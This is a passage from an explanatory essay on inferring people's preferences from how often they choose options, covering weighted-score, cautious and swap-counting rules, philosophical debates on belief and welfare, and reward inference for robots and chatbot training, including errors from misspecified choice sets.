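| Scarf, book, candle | 60–40 | 60–40 | 60–40 |
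| Scarf, book, mug | 10–90 | 60–40 | 35–65 |

The scarf wins two out of three menus on weekdays and two out of three at weekends, but only one in the pooled data. This is because it won narrowly and lost heavily.

Combination means that if the scarf and the book tie on two sets of data, they also tie on every mixture of the two. On a graph with an axis for each share, the points where they tie form a flat surface, with the scarf ahead on one side and the book ahead on the other. The equation of a flat surface sets a weighted sum of the shares equal to a constant. Chambers and Hayashi prove that the surfaces for different pairs of options fit together, so that each option's score is a weighted sum of shares and the ranking follows the scores. The proof requires at least four options. It also assumes that a strict ranking survives very small changes in the shares, and that some pattern of choices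 would produce any given ranking of any four options.

The weights could still be strange. The scarf's score might rise when the friend picks a candle from a menu that has no scarf on it. Chambers and Hayashi therefore add an independence condition. The ranking of the scarf against the book may depend only on how often the friend picks each of those two from each menu, and picking the scarf more often, or the book less often, can only help the scarf. They also require options that the friend never picks to tie. The score then becomes

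score(x) = the sum of weight(x, A) × P(x, A) over all menus A that contain x.

The weights are all positive, and for any rule they are unique up to a common multiplier. (Small menus need extra conditions. On a menu of two, for example, independence imposes no constraint, because one option's gain is always the other's loss.) If renaming the options doesn't change the result, a menu's weight depends only on how many options it has.

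### Two sets of weights, two presents

In the original example, the scarf has a share of 1 on the menu of two and 0 on the menu of three, and the book has the reverse. The scarf's score is therefore the weight of a menu of two, and the book's is the weight of a menu of three:

| Weight of a menu of two | Weight of a menu of three | Scarf | Book | Candle | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Scarf |
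| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Book |

The choice of weights can also change the ranking when the friend doesn't always choose the same thing from the same menu. Suppose they take the scarf 70 per cent of the time from the pair, but from the menu of three they take the scarf 20 per cent of the time, the book 70 per cent and the candle 10 per cent. The first set of weights gives the scarf a score of 1.6 and the book 1.3, while the second gives the scarf 1.1 and the book 1.7.

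Both sets of weights satisfy combination and independence, and watching the friend choose from these menus for longer wouldn't show which is right, so the observer has to supply the weights. In the published version of their paper, Chambers and Hayashi (2012) argue that any method of inferring a person's welfare from choices is subjective and depends on the economist, who needs a "prior view" of how important or representative each choice is.

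Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, reject attempts to resolve a conflict between two choices by asking the person which one to follow. The friend's answer would be one more choice in one more setting, and letting it overrule the other two would be another judgement that the choices don't support. Asking the friend to confirm that judgement would raise the same question again.

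An observer may still have good reasons for using particular weights. Someone who thinks people choose better from simple menus will give more weight to the pair, as will someone who suspects that the candle acted as a decoy for the book. But if the friend learned something useful about the book from seeing the candle, as in the case of the frog legs and the steak tartare, the menu of three deserves more weight. Chambers and Hayashi also suggest giving extra weight to options picked from the end of a list, since people are less likely to choose those. All these reasons depend on knowing something about the friend or the setting besides what the friend picked.

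The weights matter much less when the choices are consistent. Suppose the friend always takes the scarf when it is offered, and otherwise prefers the book to the candle. Over all four menus, the scarf wins two pairs and the menu of three, the book wins one pair, and the candle wins nothing. Any positive weights that depend only on menu size then rank them scarf, book, candle.

### Why raw counts mislead

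Chambers and Hayashi warn against the simpler method of counting how often the friend picks each present. In their example, {scarf, book} comes up ten times and each of the other two pairs comes up once. Suppose the friend takes the scarf five times and the book five times from the first pair, and takes the candle both times it is available. The totals are 5, 5 and 2, so the candle comes last even though the friend has never turned it down. If we instead add up each present's share of the choices from each pair, the candle scores 2 and the others score 0.5 each.

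Using shares discards information about how much evidence there is for each one. A single choice of the candle over the book now counts as much as ten choices between the scarf and the book.

Shares also don't help if one option is on more menus than another. Suppose the friend likes the scarf best, but it is only on the menu {scarf, book}. The book is also on two other menus, one with the candle and one with the mug, and is chosen from both. With equal weights, the book scores 2 and the scarf scores 1. Chambers and Hayashi suggest dividing each weight by the number of menus that the option is on, which gives the scarf 1 and the book 2/3. This puts the scarf first, but the method can fail when options are compared with different alternatives. If the only menus were {scarf, book} and {candle, mug}, and the friend ranked the four items in that order, the candle would score 1 and the book 0,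 even though the friend prefers the book.

### Ranking only where choices never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel's rule uses no weights. It ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. The friend has picked the scarf when the book was available and the book when the scarf was available, so the rule leaves those two unranked, but it ranks the book above the candle.

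The scarf and the candle were together only on the menu of three, where the friend took neither, so a literal reading of the rule would rank each above the other. Bernheim and Rangel prevent this by assuming that the observer knows what the person would choose from every menu. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) applies the rule to incomplete data by also requiring that the person sometimes picks the higher option when the lower one is available. This leaves the scarf and the candle unranked too. The rule can be used to advise against the candle, but not to choose between the scarf and the book.

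The advantage of this cautious rule is that nothing on a menu ever ranks above what the friend chose from it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property can rank more pairs. In the example, ranking the scarf above the book would imply that the friend chose badly from the menu of three, and the reverse ranking would imply that they chose badly from the pair.

The ranking also can't be circular if the observer knows the choices from every menu. Suppose the scarf ranked above the book, the book above the candle and the candle above the scarf. Then the friend could never pick anything from the menu of three, because every option would have another ranked above it.

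The drawback is that the rule ignores frequency. It leaves x and y unranked even if someone picks y over x only once in a thousand choices. Under Luce's rule, every option has some chance of being picked from any menu that contains it, so with enough observations the cautious rule would rank nothing. In *Behavioural welfare analysis and revealed preference*, Caliari makes a similar complaint about current methods, some of which produce coarser rankings as the data grow.

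Bernheim and Rangel considered following the majority of choices and ignoring the exceptions, but saw two problems. An analyst can divide settings as finely as they like, so the number of settings in which an option is chosen depends on how the analyst divides them. And the exception may be the only time the person understood the options properly. They prefer to discard a choice only if there is evidence that the person misperceived the menu. For example, if the friend hadn't noticed the scarf among the three presents, the observer could ignore that choice and rank the scarf above the book.

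In practice, the rule may leave fewer options undecided than one would expect. Bouacida and Martin applied it to 102 students who chose between payment plans and to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. The choices of all the shoppers and 53 per cent of the students contained circles. For these people, the rule still narrowed each menu to about 1.3 options on average. But the grocery data didn't cover every menu, and the rule's own ranking contained a circle for about 19 per cent of the shoppers.

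### The fewest swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the complete ranking that comes closest to the choices. For each choice, they count how many options on the menu the ranking places above the one that the person picked. These are the options that would have to swap places with the chosen one for the choice to fit the ranking. They then select the ranking with the fewest swaps in total. If the friend has made each choice once, the counts are:

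| Ranking | Swaps on the menu of two | Swaps on the menu of three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf, book, candle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scarf, candle, book | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Book, scarf, candle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Book, candle, scarf | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Candle, scarf, book | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Candle, book, scarf | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Three rankings tie, and they disagree about the present. The tie breaks if one menu comes up more often than the other. If the friend chooses seven times from the pair and three times from the three-item menu, always making the same choice from each, the first ranking needs three swaps and every other ranking needs at least six. The rule then recommends the scarf. If the two menus' counts were reversed, it would recommend the book. The weights come from how often the friend happened to face each menu, which is the information that Chambers and Hayashi deliberately removed.

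Apesteguia and Ballester have a larger example in which this makes a great difference. In terms of the presents, and with 100 choices, it could look like this:

| Menu | Times | The friend always picks |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf, book | 49 | Scarf |
| Book, candle | 49 | Book |
| Scarf, candle | 1 | Candle |
| Scarf, book, candle | 1 | Book |

The ranking scarf, book, candle needs only two swaps, and any other needs at least 49, so the swaps rule recommends the scarf. The cautious rule ranks the book above the candle and the candle above the scarf, so the book is the only present that nothing beats. Chambers and Hayashi's scores also put the book first, whatever weights the observer gives to menus of two and three, because the book wins a pair and the menu of three, while each of the others wins only one pair. Someone who thinks the two single choices were slips should probably give the scarf.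 But if the friend faced the first two menus so often only because a shop had run out of other things, the counts of 49 are a poor reason to ignore the two single choices.

The swaps rule can find the friend's true ranking even if the friend sometimes makes mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it does so if, for every pair of options, the friend picks the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. If a ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order, exchanging them affects only the choices in which the friend picked one of the two while the other was available. Since the friend picked the better one more often, the exchange reduces the number of swaps. Repeating this step eventually produces the true ranking, so every other ranking needs more swaps.

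The condition holds in the logit model and in models where people occasionally pick at random. Lu and Netzer extended the result to shopping baskets, under a similar condition that some models of imperfect choice violate. The condition can also fail when people overlook options. The person who liked coffee best but kept it at the back of the cupboard chose tea twice as often as coffee when all three drinks were available, so the swaps rule would put tea first. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest a version for such cases in which some swaps count more than others, but the observer would then have to decide how much each swap counts.

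### The average chance of winning

Another way to use the frequencies is to give each option its average chance of winning against the others in pairs. With n options,

score(x) = the sum of P(x, {x, y}) over all other options y, divided by n − 1.

This is a Borda-style score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Some methods of training AI systems on people's comparisons end up learning this score. It is a special case of Chambers and Hayashi's weighted sum, with data from every pair and equal weights, so it satisfies combination.

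For the presents, the score doesn't count the choice from the menu of three, and it depends on two pairs that the friend hasn't chosen from. The scarf has won one of its two comparisons and the book has lost one of its two, so the scarf will score at least 1/2 and the book at most 1/2. We therefore still know that the scarf can't rank below the book, although the candle could rank above both if the friend usually chooses it over each of them.

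Unlike the cautious rule, the Borda-style score ranks every option and uses how often each one wins. If Luce's rule holds, the score orders the options by their Luce weights, because an option with a larger weight does better against every rival. If the rule fails, the score may contradict a direct comparison. Suppose the friend picks the scarf over the book 60 per cent of the time and over the candle equally often, but picks the book over the candle 90 per cent of the time. The scarf scores 0.60 and the book scores (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65, so the book ranks first even though the friend usually picks the scarf over it. If the observer dropped the candle, the scarf would rank first. Adding a second candle in another colour would raise the book's score to 0.73 and leave the scarf's at 0.60. The observer therefore affects the ranking by choosing which options to include, even though the formula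 gives every pair the same weight.

The score can also favour options that are hard to compare with a strong rival. Of the two equal rectangles in He and Natenzon's example, the one that was harder to compare with the larger rectangle scores 0.42 and the other scores 0.33.

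## Choice, belief and what the chooser wants

All the rules for ranking the presents count a pick of the scarf in the scarf's favour. They assume that people tend to pick what they want. In the breakfast record, the step from "chose tea more often" to "wants tea more" relies on four premises:

- The person knew that both tea and coffee were available.
- They had true beliefs about what each drink would do for them.
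- They chose tea for itself, and not for something else that came with it.
- They had a settled preference between the drinks, which their choices expressed.

Someone who makes tea without noticing the coffee at the back of the cupboard isn't choosing tea over coffee. A false belief can also remove an option from consideration. In an example by the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony have opposite preferences but eat at the same pizzeria. Vincent goes there because he likes it better than its rival, Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed.

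### Petrol and tonic

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, an observer who records only what went into the glass will conclude that he likes petrol. Beck (2024) gives a milder example in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would probably be wrong about what she eats next.

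Choosing something repeatedly corrects some false beliefs about it. A person might drink petrol and tonic once, thinking the petrol is gin, but would not do so on 100 evenings, so a high choice frequency is some evidence that the chooser knows what the drink tastes like. But experience corrects only the beliefs it tests. Someone who drinks tea every morning because they think it prevents heart disease may never find out whether it does, and could go on choosing it for decades while preferring the taste of coffee.

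Even a large and varied set of choices can fit more than one pair of beliefs and desires. Suppose two people bet on tomorrow's weather, and both would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry:

| | Chance of rain, in their view | Worth of £1 if it rains | Worth of £1 if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Ned | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Rosa thinks rain is more likely. Ned thinks the chances are even, but he takes taxis when it rains, so money is worth more to him then. Now consider any bet that pays £a if it rains and £b if it stays dry. Its expected worth is

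for Rosa: 0.6 × 1 × a + 0.4 × 1 × b = 0.6a + 0.4b,

for Ned: 0.5 × 1.2 × a + 0.5 × 0.8 × b = 0.6a + 0.4b.

They will make the same choice from every menu of such bets, because their choices depend only on the strength of a belief multiplied by the worth of the prize. L. J. Savage, whose decision theory derives both beliefs and utilities from choices, avoids the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same whether or not it rains. This assumption is about desires, and no choice among these bets could test it. The observer could ask Ned whether he expects rain, but his answer would be a different kind of evidence from his bets.

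### Tea for the nerves

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes a flatmate who sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second morning she had an important meeting and chose tea to keep her nerves down.

If Thoma had such meetings on six days out of ten, she would choose tea more often than coffee and still like the taste of coffee better every day. The tally accurately records what she drinks, but on those six days she chooses tea because she wants to be calm. An observer who understood this could predict that she would switch if someone bought decaffeinated coffee, while one who had only the tally would expect her to stay with tea.

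In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) suggests questions that help tell whether someone does something for its own sake. One is how they would feel if they could get the same benefits without doing it. A driver who watches the road to avoid a crash would gladly let a machine take over. Someone who is open with friends because they consider openness part of friendship wouldn't want a clone to do it for them, even if the friendships turned out just as well. These questions require the person to know their own reasons and report them honestly.

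### Hausman and Thoma on what preferences are

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences, as economists use the term, are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one option against another, and subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them. They are total because they take in everything the person considers relevant, including moral commitments. Once someone's beliefs and constraints are known, only their preferences remain to determine the choice. Hausman allows that a total evaluation may rest on a whim.

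He gives several reasons for not treating preferences and choices as the same thing. The same preferences lead to different choices when beliefs differ, as Tony's visit to the wrong pizzeria shows. People also have preferences about things they can't choose. For example, no single voter decides who wins an election, but a voter's preference about the winner explains the vote. And if "David prefers x" meant only that David chooses x, it couldn't explain why he chose it.

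Thoma defends the reading that Hausman rejects, on which an economist who says that someone prefers a to b means only that they do choose a over b, or would if they had the choice. People choose from habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. Thoma defends this reading because a theory that leaves the causes of choice open can cover all of these cases, provided that the choices are consistent, and not because of the old behaviourist suspicion of everything mental.

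Thoma's main argument uses the coffee and tea example. If the only options are "coffee" and "tea", no consistent strict ranking fits both mornings, so the flatmate has to describe the options in more detail, such as "coffee before an important meeting". To cover other mornings, he may also have to include how nice the coffee is, whether the milk is running out and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker. Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to anything so specific. They have simpler attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee and wanting to stay calm, and on a given morning one of these matters more. So she takes the detailed preferences in the model to be a summary of choices, from which an observer can try to infer the simpler attitudes.

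Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts "a limited mentalism", under which the economist must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs. Sam's choice of the wasabi therefore counts as a choice of something she took to be avocado cream. The description must also include any feature that would change the choice if the agent believed it was present or absent. Preferences are still choices on this account, but they are choices between options as the agent sees them.

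Hausman replies that choices are no more finely described than attitudes are. Thoma only drank coffee one day and tea the next, and her flatmate will be surprised again when she has tea on a quiet day because of a sore throat. Both accounts assume that preferences don't change with context, an idealisation that works well enough for limited purposes. He adds that if descriptions of the options include beliefs, Vincent and Tony no longer make the same choice, and nobody can observe what either of them chose by watching where he eats.

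Hausman also objects to the words "or would". He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. To say that he would choose the toast is to predict what he would do if he believed he had the choice, and that prediction relies on a disposition he has now. Hausman thinks this disposition is a mental preference. He concedes to Guala that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in a broader sense, so his own account covers only human ones.

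Beck raises a similar objection to Thoma's rule for describing options. The features that would change someone's choice are the ones the person cares about, so an economist who looks for them is already collecting information about motives. Thoma could answer that further choices would reveal these features without any theory of motives. In principle they would, but the list of things that might matter at breakfast is endless, and an observer who checks for meetings but not for the phase of the moon is using some idea of what people care about.

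Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which nobody sees but which physicists have good reason to think are real. Beck suggests that a preference could be whatever internal mechanism plays the role that economic theory gives to preferences, in which case economists can leave its details to psychologists. To show how this differs from the behavioural reading, he describes an observer who sees Thoma only on days without meetings. "She always ranks coffee above tea" perfectly summarises the choices this observer sees, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism that produced them, because that mechanism also responds to meetings. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* defends the behavioural reading, arguing that patterns of choice can explain behaviour, for instance when the environment is one of the main causes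 of that behaviour.

For interpreting a table of choice frequencies, Hausman's and Thoma's views differ less than they seem to. To infer people's preferences from their choices, Hausman needs to know what they believed, and Thoma needs to know it to say what they chose. Without that information, neither could infer a desire for tea from a count of 60 teas.

### Seventy per cent coffee

In an online discussion about how to give AI systems human goals, one participant proposed that a preference is a probability distribution over the choices we expect someone to make. His own preference at breakfast, for example, would be 70 per cent coffee and 30 per cent tea. Someone replied that people aren't fully rational, so their preferences don't always match their choices. The first participant answered that one could equally say that every person is six feet tall, plus or minus some noise. He thought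 that we impose the division into preference and error, and that predicting behaviour might be easier without it.

His proposal would make preferences easy to measure, but it leaves no room for mistakes. The man with the petrol would have preferred petrol, and Sam would have preferred wasabi. The participant who defended the division pointed out that people largely agree about what counts as an error. Hardly anyone thinks that a person's drunken choices are as good a guide to their values as their sober ones, although drink can also free people from inhibitions that were themselves irrational. (Whether an algorithm could separate error from desire is a further question.)

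The distribution also belongs to one situation. "Seventy per cent coffee" tells us nothing about what the person would do if the coffee were decaffeinated, or if they learned something new about tea. The researcher Jessica Taylor has suggested that a claim about someone's real values should predict what they would do in substantially different situations, including ones in which they have other information or expect other people to behave differently. Her condition separates two explanations that fit the petrol drinker's behaviour equally well:

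| Change | If he wants gin | If he wants petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Someone labels the bottle "petrol" | He puts it down | He drinks it |
| Someone puts a bottle labelled "gin" beside it | He switches | He stays with the petrol |

Many choices depend on what the chooser expects other people to do. Someone may use a social network every day only because all their friends do, and would leave at once if they expected their friends to leave too. Their daily visits don't show that they are glad the network exists.

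Taylor's condition is more modest than one based on what someone would choose if they knew everything, which nobody can work out. An observer can often change one piece of information and see what the person then chooses. But predicting choices in new situations requires a model of the whole person, including how they reason and what they notice, and the accuracy of the inferred preferences will depend on the accuracy of that model.

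People can also be wrong about their own preferences. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but believes today that they will still want apples. If asked today what to buy for tomorrow, they will give a sincere but wrong answer. The paper argues for assessing preferences over a period rather than at a single moment. Choice frequencies have an advantage here, because a month of choices would show the switches from apples to oranges that the person failed to foresee.

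### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

So far the person has had a preference, and the difficulty was to find it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment that casts doubt on this. They asked 173 students to choose between the two bets in each of six pairs, of which this is one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
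| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Later, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Of the 173 students, 127 (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, was much rarer, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the chance of losing. When people choose between bets, they give more weight to the odds.

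These reversals are a problem for inferring value from choice frequencies. A student might choose the safe bet 80 times out of 100, yet ask for less money for it than for the other bet every time. Repeating the choice would estimate more precisely how often the student picks the safe bet, but it couldn't show whether the student's choices or prices better reflect what the bets are worth to them.

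One reply is that the preference is real and the prices are mistakes. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also offering each bet against a fixed sum. Suppose a student chooses the safe bet but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $6. If the student then takes $4 over the long shot, they have priced the long shot too high by the standard of their own choices. Overpricing the long shot alone explained about two-thirds of the reversals, and only about one in ten involved choices that went in a circle. So most of these people had choices that fitted a consistent ranking. But the test measures prices against choices, and someone who trusted prices more could describe the same answers as a run of bad choices.

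Hayden and Niv report in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that Lichtenstein and Slovic drew a more radical conclusion. They proposed that people often have no stored preference and construct one when asked. Different questions then lead people to construct different preferences, and none of their answers is a distorted version of a true one.

### Do brains store values?

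Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011), in *Does the brain calculate value?*, sort theories of choice by how much they rely on stored values. At one extreme, the brain gives each option its own value and picks the highest. In intermediate theories, the brain computes values, but each option's value is affected by the other options. At the other extreme, the brain only compares options. Vlaev and colleagues liken this to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two objects without showing the weight of either.

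Decision by sampling is one theory in which people choose only by making comparisons, without working out what any option is worth. Someone who wonders whether £3 is a lot for a coffee compares it with other prices that come to mind, so it will look cheap if they have just been in an airport and expensive if they usually pay £1.50. Each option has a counter that goes up whenever a comparison favours it, and the person picks the option whose counter first reaches a threshold.

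Vlaev and colleagues support this view with an experiment on pain. One might expect people to have a stable price for avoiding pain, if they have one for anything. Participants received one electric shock and then said how much they would pay, out of money given to them for that trial, to avoid 15 more. They offered more to avoid a given pain when it was worse than the pains in recent trials. Their offers also depended heavily on the cash they had for that trial, and much less on their overall wealth.

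Hayden and Niv go further and question whether brains normally compute values at all. An animal can learn what to do by strengthening whichever actions turn out better than expected. In their example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that learns this way may end up always choosing the third action, which is as good as any other policy. The strengths of its four tendencies could then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it would choose the fourth action no more often than the worst, even though the fourth is as good as the third. Its choice frequencies would identify one of the best actions but give no information about the value of the rest.

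Hayden and Niv also doubt the evidence from recordings of single brain cells. Researchers have found cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, that fire more for better rewards. But in the original study, these cells responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Hayden and Niv think this pattern looks more like the outcome of a comparison than the values being compared. They propose a stricter test. If cells represent value on a single scale, they should respond to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together as they do to one offer of 0.2, even if the animal has never encountered that combination before. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had run this test.

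The case against stored values is not conclusive. Hayden and Niv accept that brains can compute values when necessary, and that some recordings show responses that stay more stable when the alternatives change. They also grant that theories with values can explain many effects of context, if the brain rescales values to fit the current range. Vlaev and colleagues note that some neuroscientists still favour a two-stage account, in which the brain values the options and then chooses. The disagreement is partly about which explanation to adopt by default, since a summary of someone's past choices will correlate with anything in the brain that affects those choices.

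Most economists could accept either result. Milton Friedman compared people who maximise utility to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry. Vlaev and colleagues add that people who keep comparing options with the same background will choose consistently even if they store no values. A person can therefore reliably prefer tea to coffee without storing a value for either. It is harder to defend the claim that tea's Luce weight of 6 measures something that was in the person's head before they chose.

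### Sour grapes

Suppose all four premises hold. The person knows the options, has true beliefs, chooses tea for itself and has a settled preference for it. We might still wonder how they came to prefer it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to want only what they can get.

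Someone who grew up in a house where coffee was too expensive for the children may decide early on that it is a nasty drink. As an adult they can afford it, but they take tea on 98 mornings out of 100. Their choices pass Taylor's condition, because cheaper coffee or better information about it would not change them. The worry is more serious when people stop wanting an education, a vote or a safe job because they never had any prospect of one. An observer who counts their choices will conclude that they are content with what they have, and a government that relied on those counts would have no reason to offer them more.

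Circumstances shape every preference, and it can be wise to give up an ambition that one can't achieve, so Elster tried to distinguish adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the city, has learned something and will probably keep that preference after moving back to the country. Someone who comes to prefer whichever place they are living in has adapted. This test requires people to have tried both options, which the people of most concern have been unable to do.

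### Choice and welfare

Adaptive preferences are one reason satisfying someone's preferences might not make their life better. Samuelson, who founded revealed-preference theory, never thought it would settle such questions. Edelman quotes his 1938 warning that nothing in his paper touched on "the problem of welfare economics", except by exposing some confusion in the older theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views of welfare: as material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, as the satisfaction of a person's wishes, and as a state of mind such as happiness. Only the second connects welfare directly to preferences, and it has trouble with wishes that rest on false information or are self-defeating. Its defenders usually respond by counting only the preferences someone would have after calm and careful thought, with all the relevant facts. The man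 with the petrol would then count as wanting gin. In harder cases, it is not easy to work out these corrected preferences from someone's actual ones.

Correcting people's mistakes wouldn't be enough to make their choices match their welfare, because people also choose for the sake of others. A parent who gives up a holiday to pay for a child's school trip may be fully informed and consistent, and still have a worse summer. If preferences are total evaluations, as Hausman holds, this sacrifice satisfies the parent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that we can't tie preferences closely to both choice and welfare. We could count only the preferences that concern the person's own life, but then someone has to decide which those are, and an outsider who does so risks paternalism.

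People also choose under pressure. In Edelman's example, Janet takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because otherwise her children won't eat. She knows what the job is like and would choose it again from the same options, so by any revealed-preference test she prefers it, but she wants better options. Edelman proposes to interview people about how they arrived at their options and to give weight only to choices that express their values. If Janet was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family and had considered several, her choice would count. If she was desperate for any job, it wouldn't, and she could say instead how she wished her situation had been different. Edelman admits that such interviews require more self-knowledge than a simple choice does and that the answers are much harder to check, and he doesn't claim that anyone could conduct them on a large scale. Companies and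 governments still use choices to measure what is good for people because choices are easy to collect and hard to fake.

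## Learning human values from behaviour

Engineers who want machines to do what people want also infer preferences from choices. Nobody can write a formula for a clean table, but people can show a robot how they clean one. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program observes behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. A machine can then plan its actions to maximise that reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

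Economists have long had similar methods for inferring what people want from the choices they make over time. Rawat and Rust show that, under common assumptions, the two fields use the same choice probabilities, given by the logit rule.

### From one purchase to a reward

Suppose a household robot watches someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive, flashy pack and a cheaper, plain one with more peanuts. The robot considers two reward functions, one for a thrifty shopper, who gets 1.39 from the plain pack and 0 from the flashy one, and one for a showy shopper, who gets the reverse. Since e^1.39 is about 4, under the logit rule with a noise level of 1, each shopper is about four times as likely to pick the pack they prefer as the other one.

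The shopper buys the flashy pack. The robot multiplies the probability it gave each reward function beforehand by the probability of this purchase under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

| Reward function | Before | Chance of buying the flashy pack | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Showy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A second flashy pack would raise the probability of "showy" from 0.8 to 0.94. The robot learns more slowly if it assumes more noise. With twice as much noise, the first purchase would give odds of 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, raising the probability only to 0.67.

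Developers use the same logit rule to train chatbots from human feedback. People see two answers to a question and pick the one they think is better. The developers then fit a reward to each answer, assuming that the picks follow the logit rule with rewards in place of utilities. Statisticians call the two-option version of this rule the Bradley–Terry model.

The developers look for the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable. If 60 people out of 100 pick one of two answers, its best-fitting reward is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher than the other's. In practice a neural network computes the reward from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

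### Mistaken menus

The peanut example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020). The shopper never saw the plain pack, because they noticed the flashy one first. Both kinds of shopper would have bought the only pack they saw with a probability of 1, so the robot should have left its probabilities at 0.5. Instead it concludes that the shopper probably likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. After three such trips it would be 98 per cent sure.

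If the person picks something that isn't on the menu the robot assumed, the robot can detect that its assumption was wrong. Freedman and colleagues studied the cases in which the choice doesn't reveal the mistake. They used four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, some containing lava. A route starts in one corner and ends at a goal in the opposite corner, or after 35 steps. Its reward depends on how much lava it crosses, how long it takes and whether it reaches the goal. The robot is given the reward for reaching the goal and has to infer how lava and time affect the reward from one route, the best on the simulated person's menu.

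For each type of mistake, the researchers drew six random pairs of menus in each grid, one for the person and one for the robot to assume. The robot made its inference twice, with the true menu and with the mistaken one, and planned a route from each. Regret is how much worse the second route was by the person's true reward:

| The robot's mistake | Best route on the person's menu? | Average regret |
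|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero for every type, so a mistaken menu often made no difference to the robot's plan. Regret can also be negative, because a single route is weak evidence and a mistake sometimes happens to raise the probability the robot assigns to the truth.

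The errors in the first two rows cancel each other exactly. If the best route is on both menus, the person picks it whichever menu they have. Swapping the menus therefore turns a case of leaving out options into a case of adding them. The same two plans switch roles, so the robot gains in one case what it loses in the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero whenever the two cases are equally likely. The argument also seems to cover the third row, where swapping the menus produces another mistake of the same type.

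The last row is by far the worst, with a regret of 24.7 in one case. As an analogy, suppose a café offers only a stale sandwich and a mouldy one, and a customer takes the stale one. The robot assumes that the options were a stale sandwich, a fresh sandwich and hot soup. The customer seems to have picked the worst option, so the robot infers that they like stale bread. In the grids, a simulated person with two terrible routes picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the options included shorter and safer routes but not the worse one, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes and as much lava as possible.

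Random menus aren't realistic, so the researchers also tested a plausible human bias in a fifth grid. People tend to assume that a route should end at something called a "goal", so the person's menu left out a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. The robot's menu included it. When the person took a long route through some lava, the robot inferred that they had rejected the safe route. Regret was 0.666, although the two menus differed by only one route.

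*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that a learned reward can include the effects of constraints and beliefs that the analyst left out. For example, if a lorry driver takes a detour because of a low bridge, a program without data on bridges may infer that the driver enjoys the detour.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a person had more options to choose from, because this makes the worst type of mistake less likely. It wouldn't have helped in the peanut case, where the robot already assumed the person had more options than they did.

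### Near-copies

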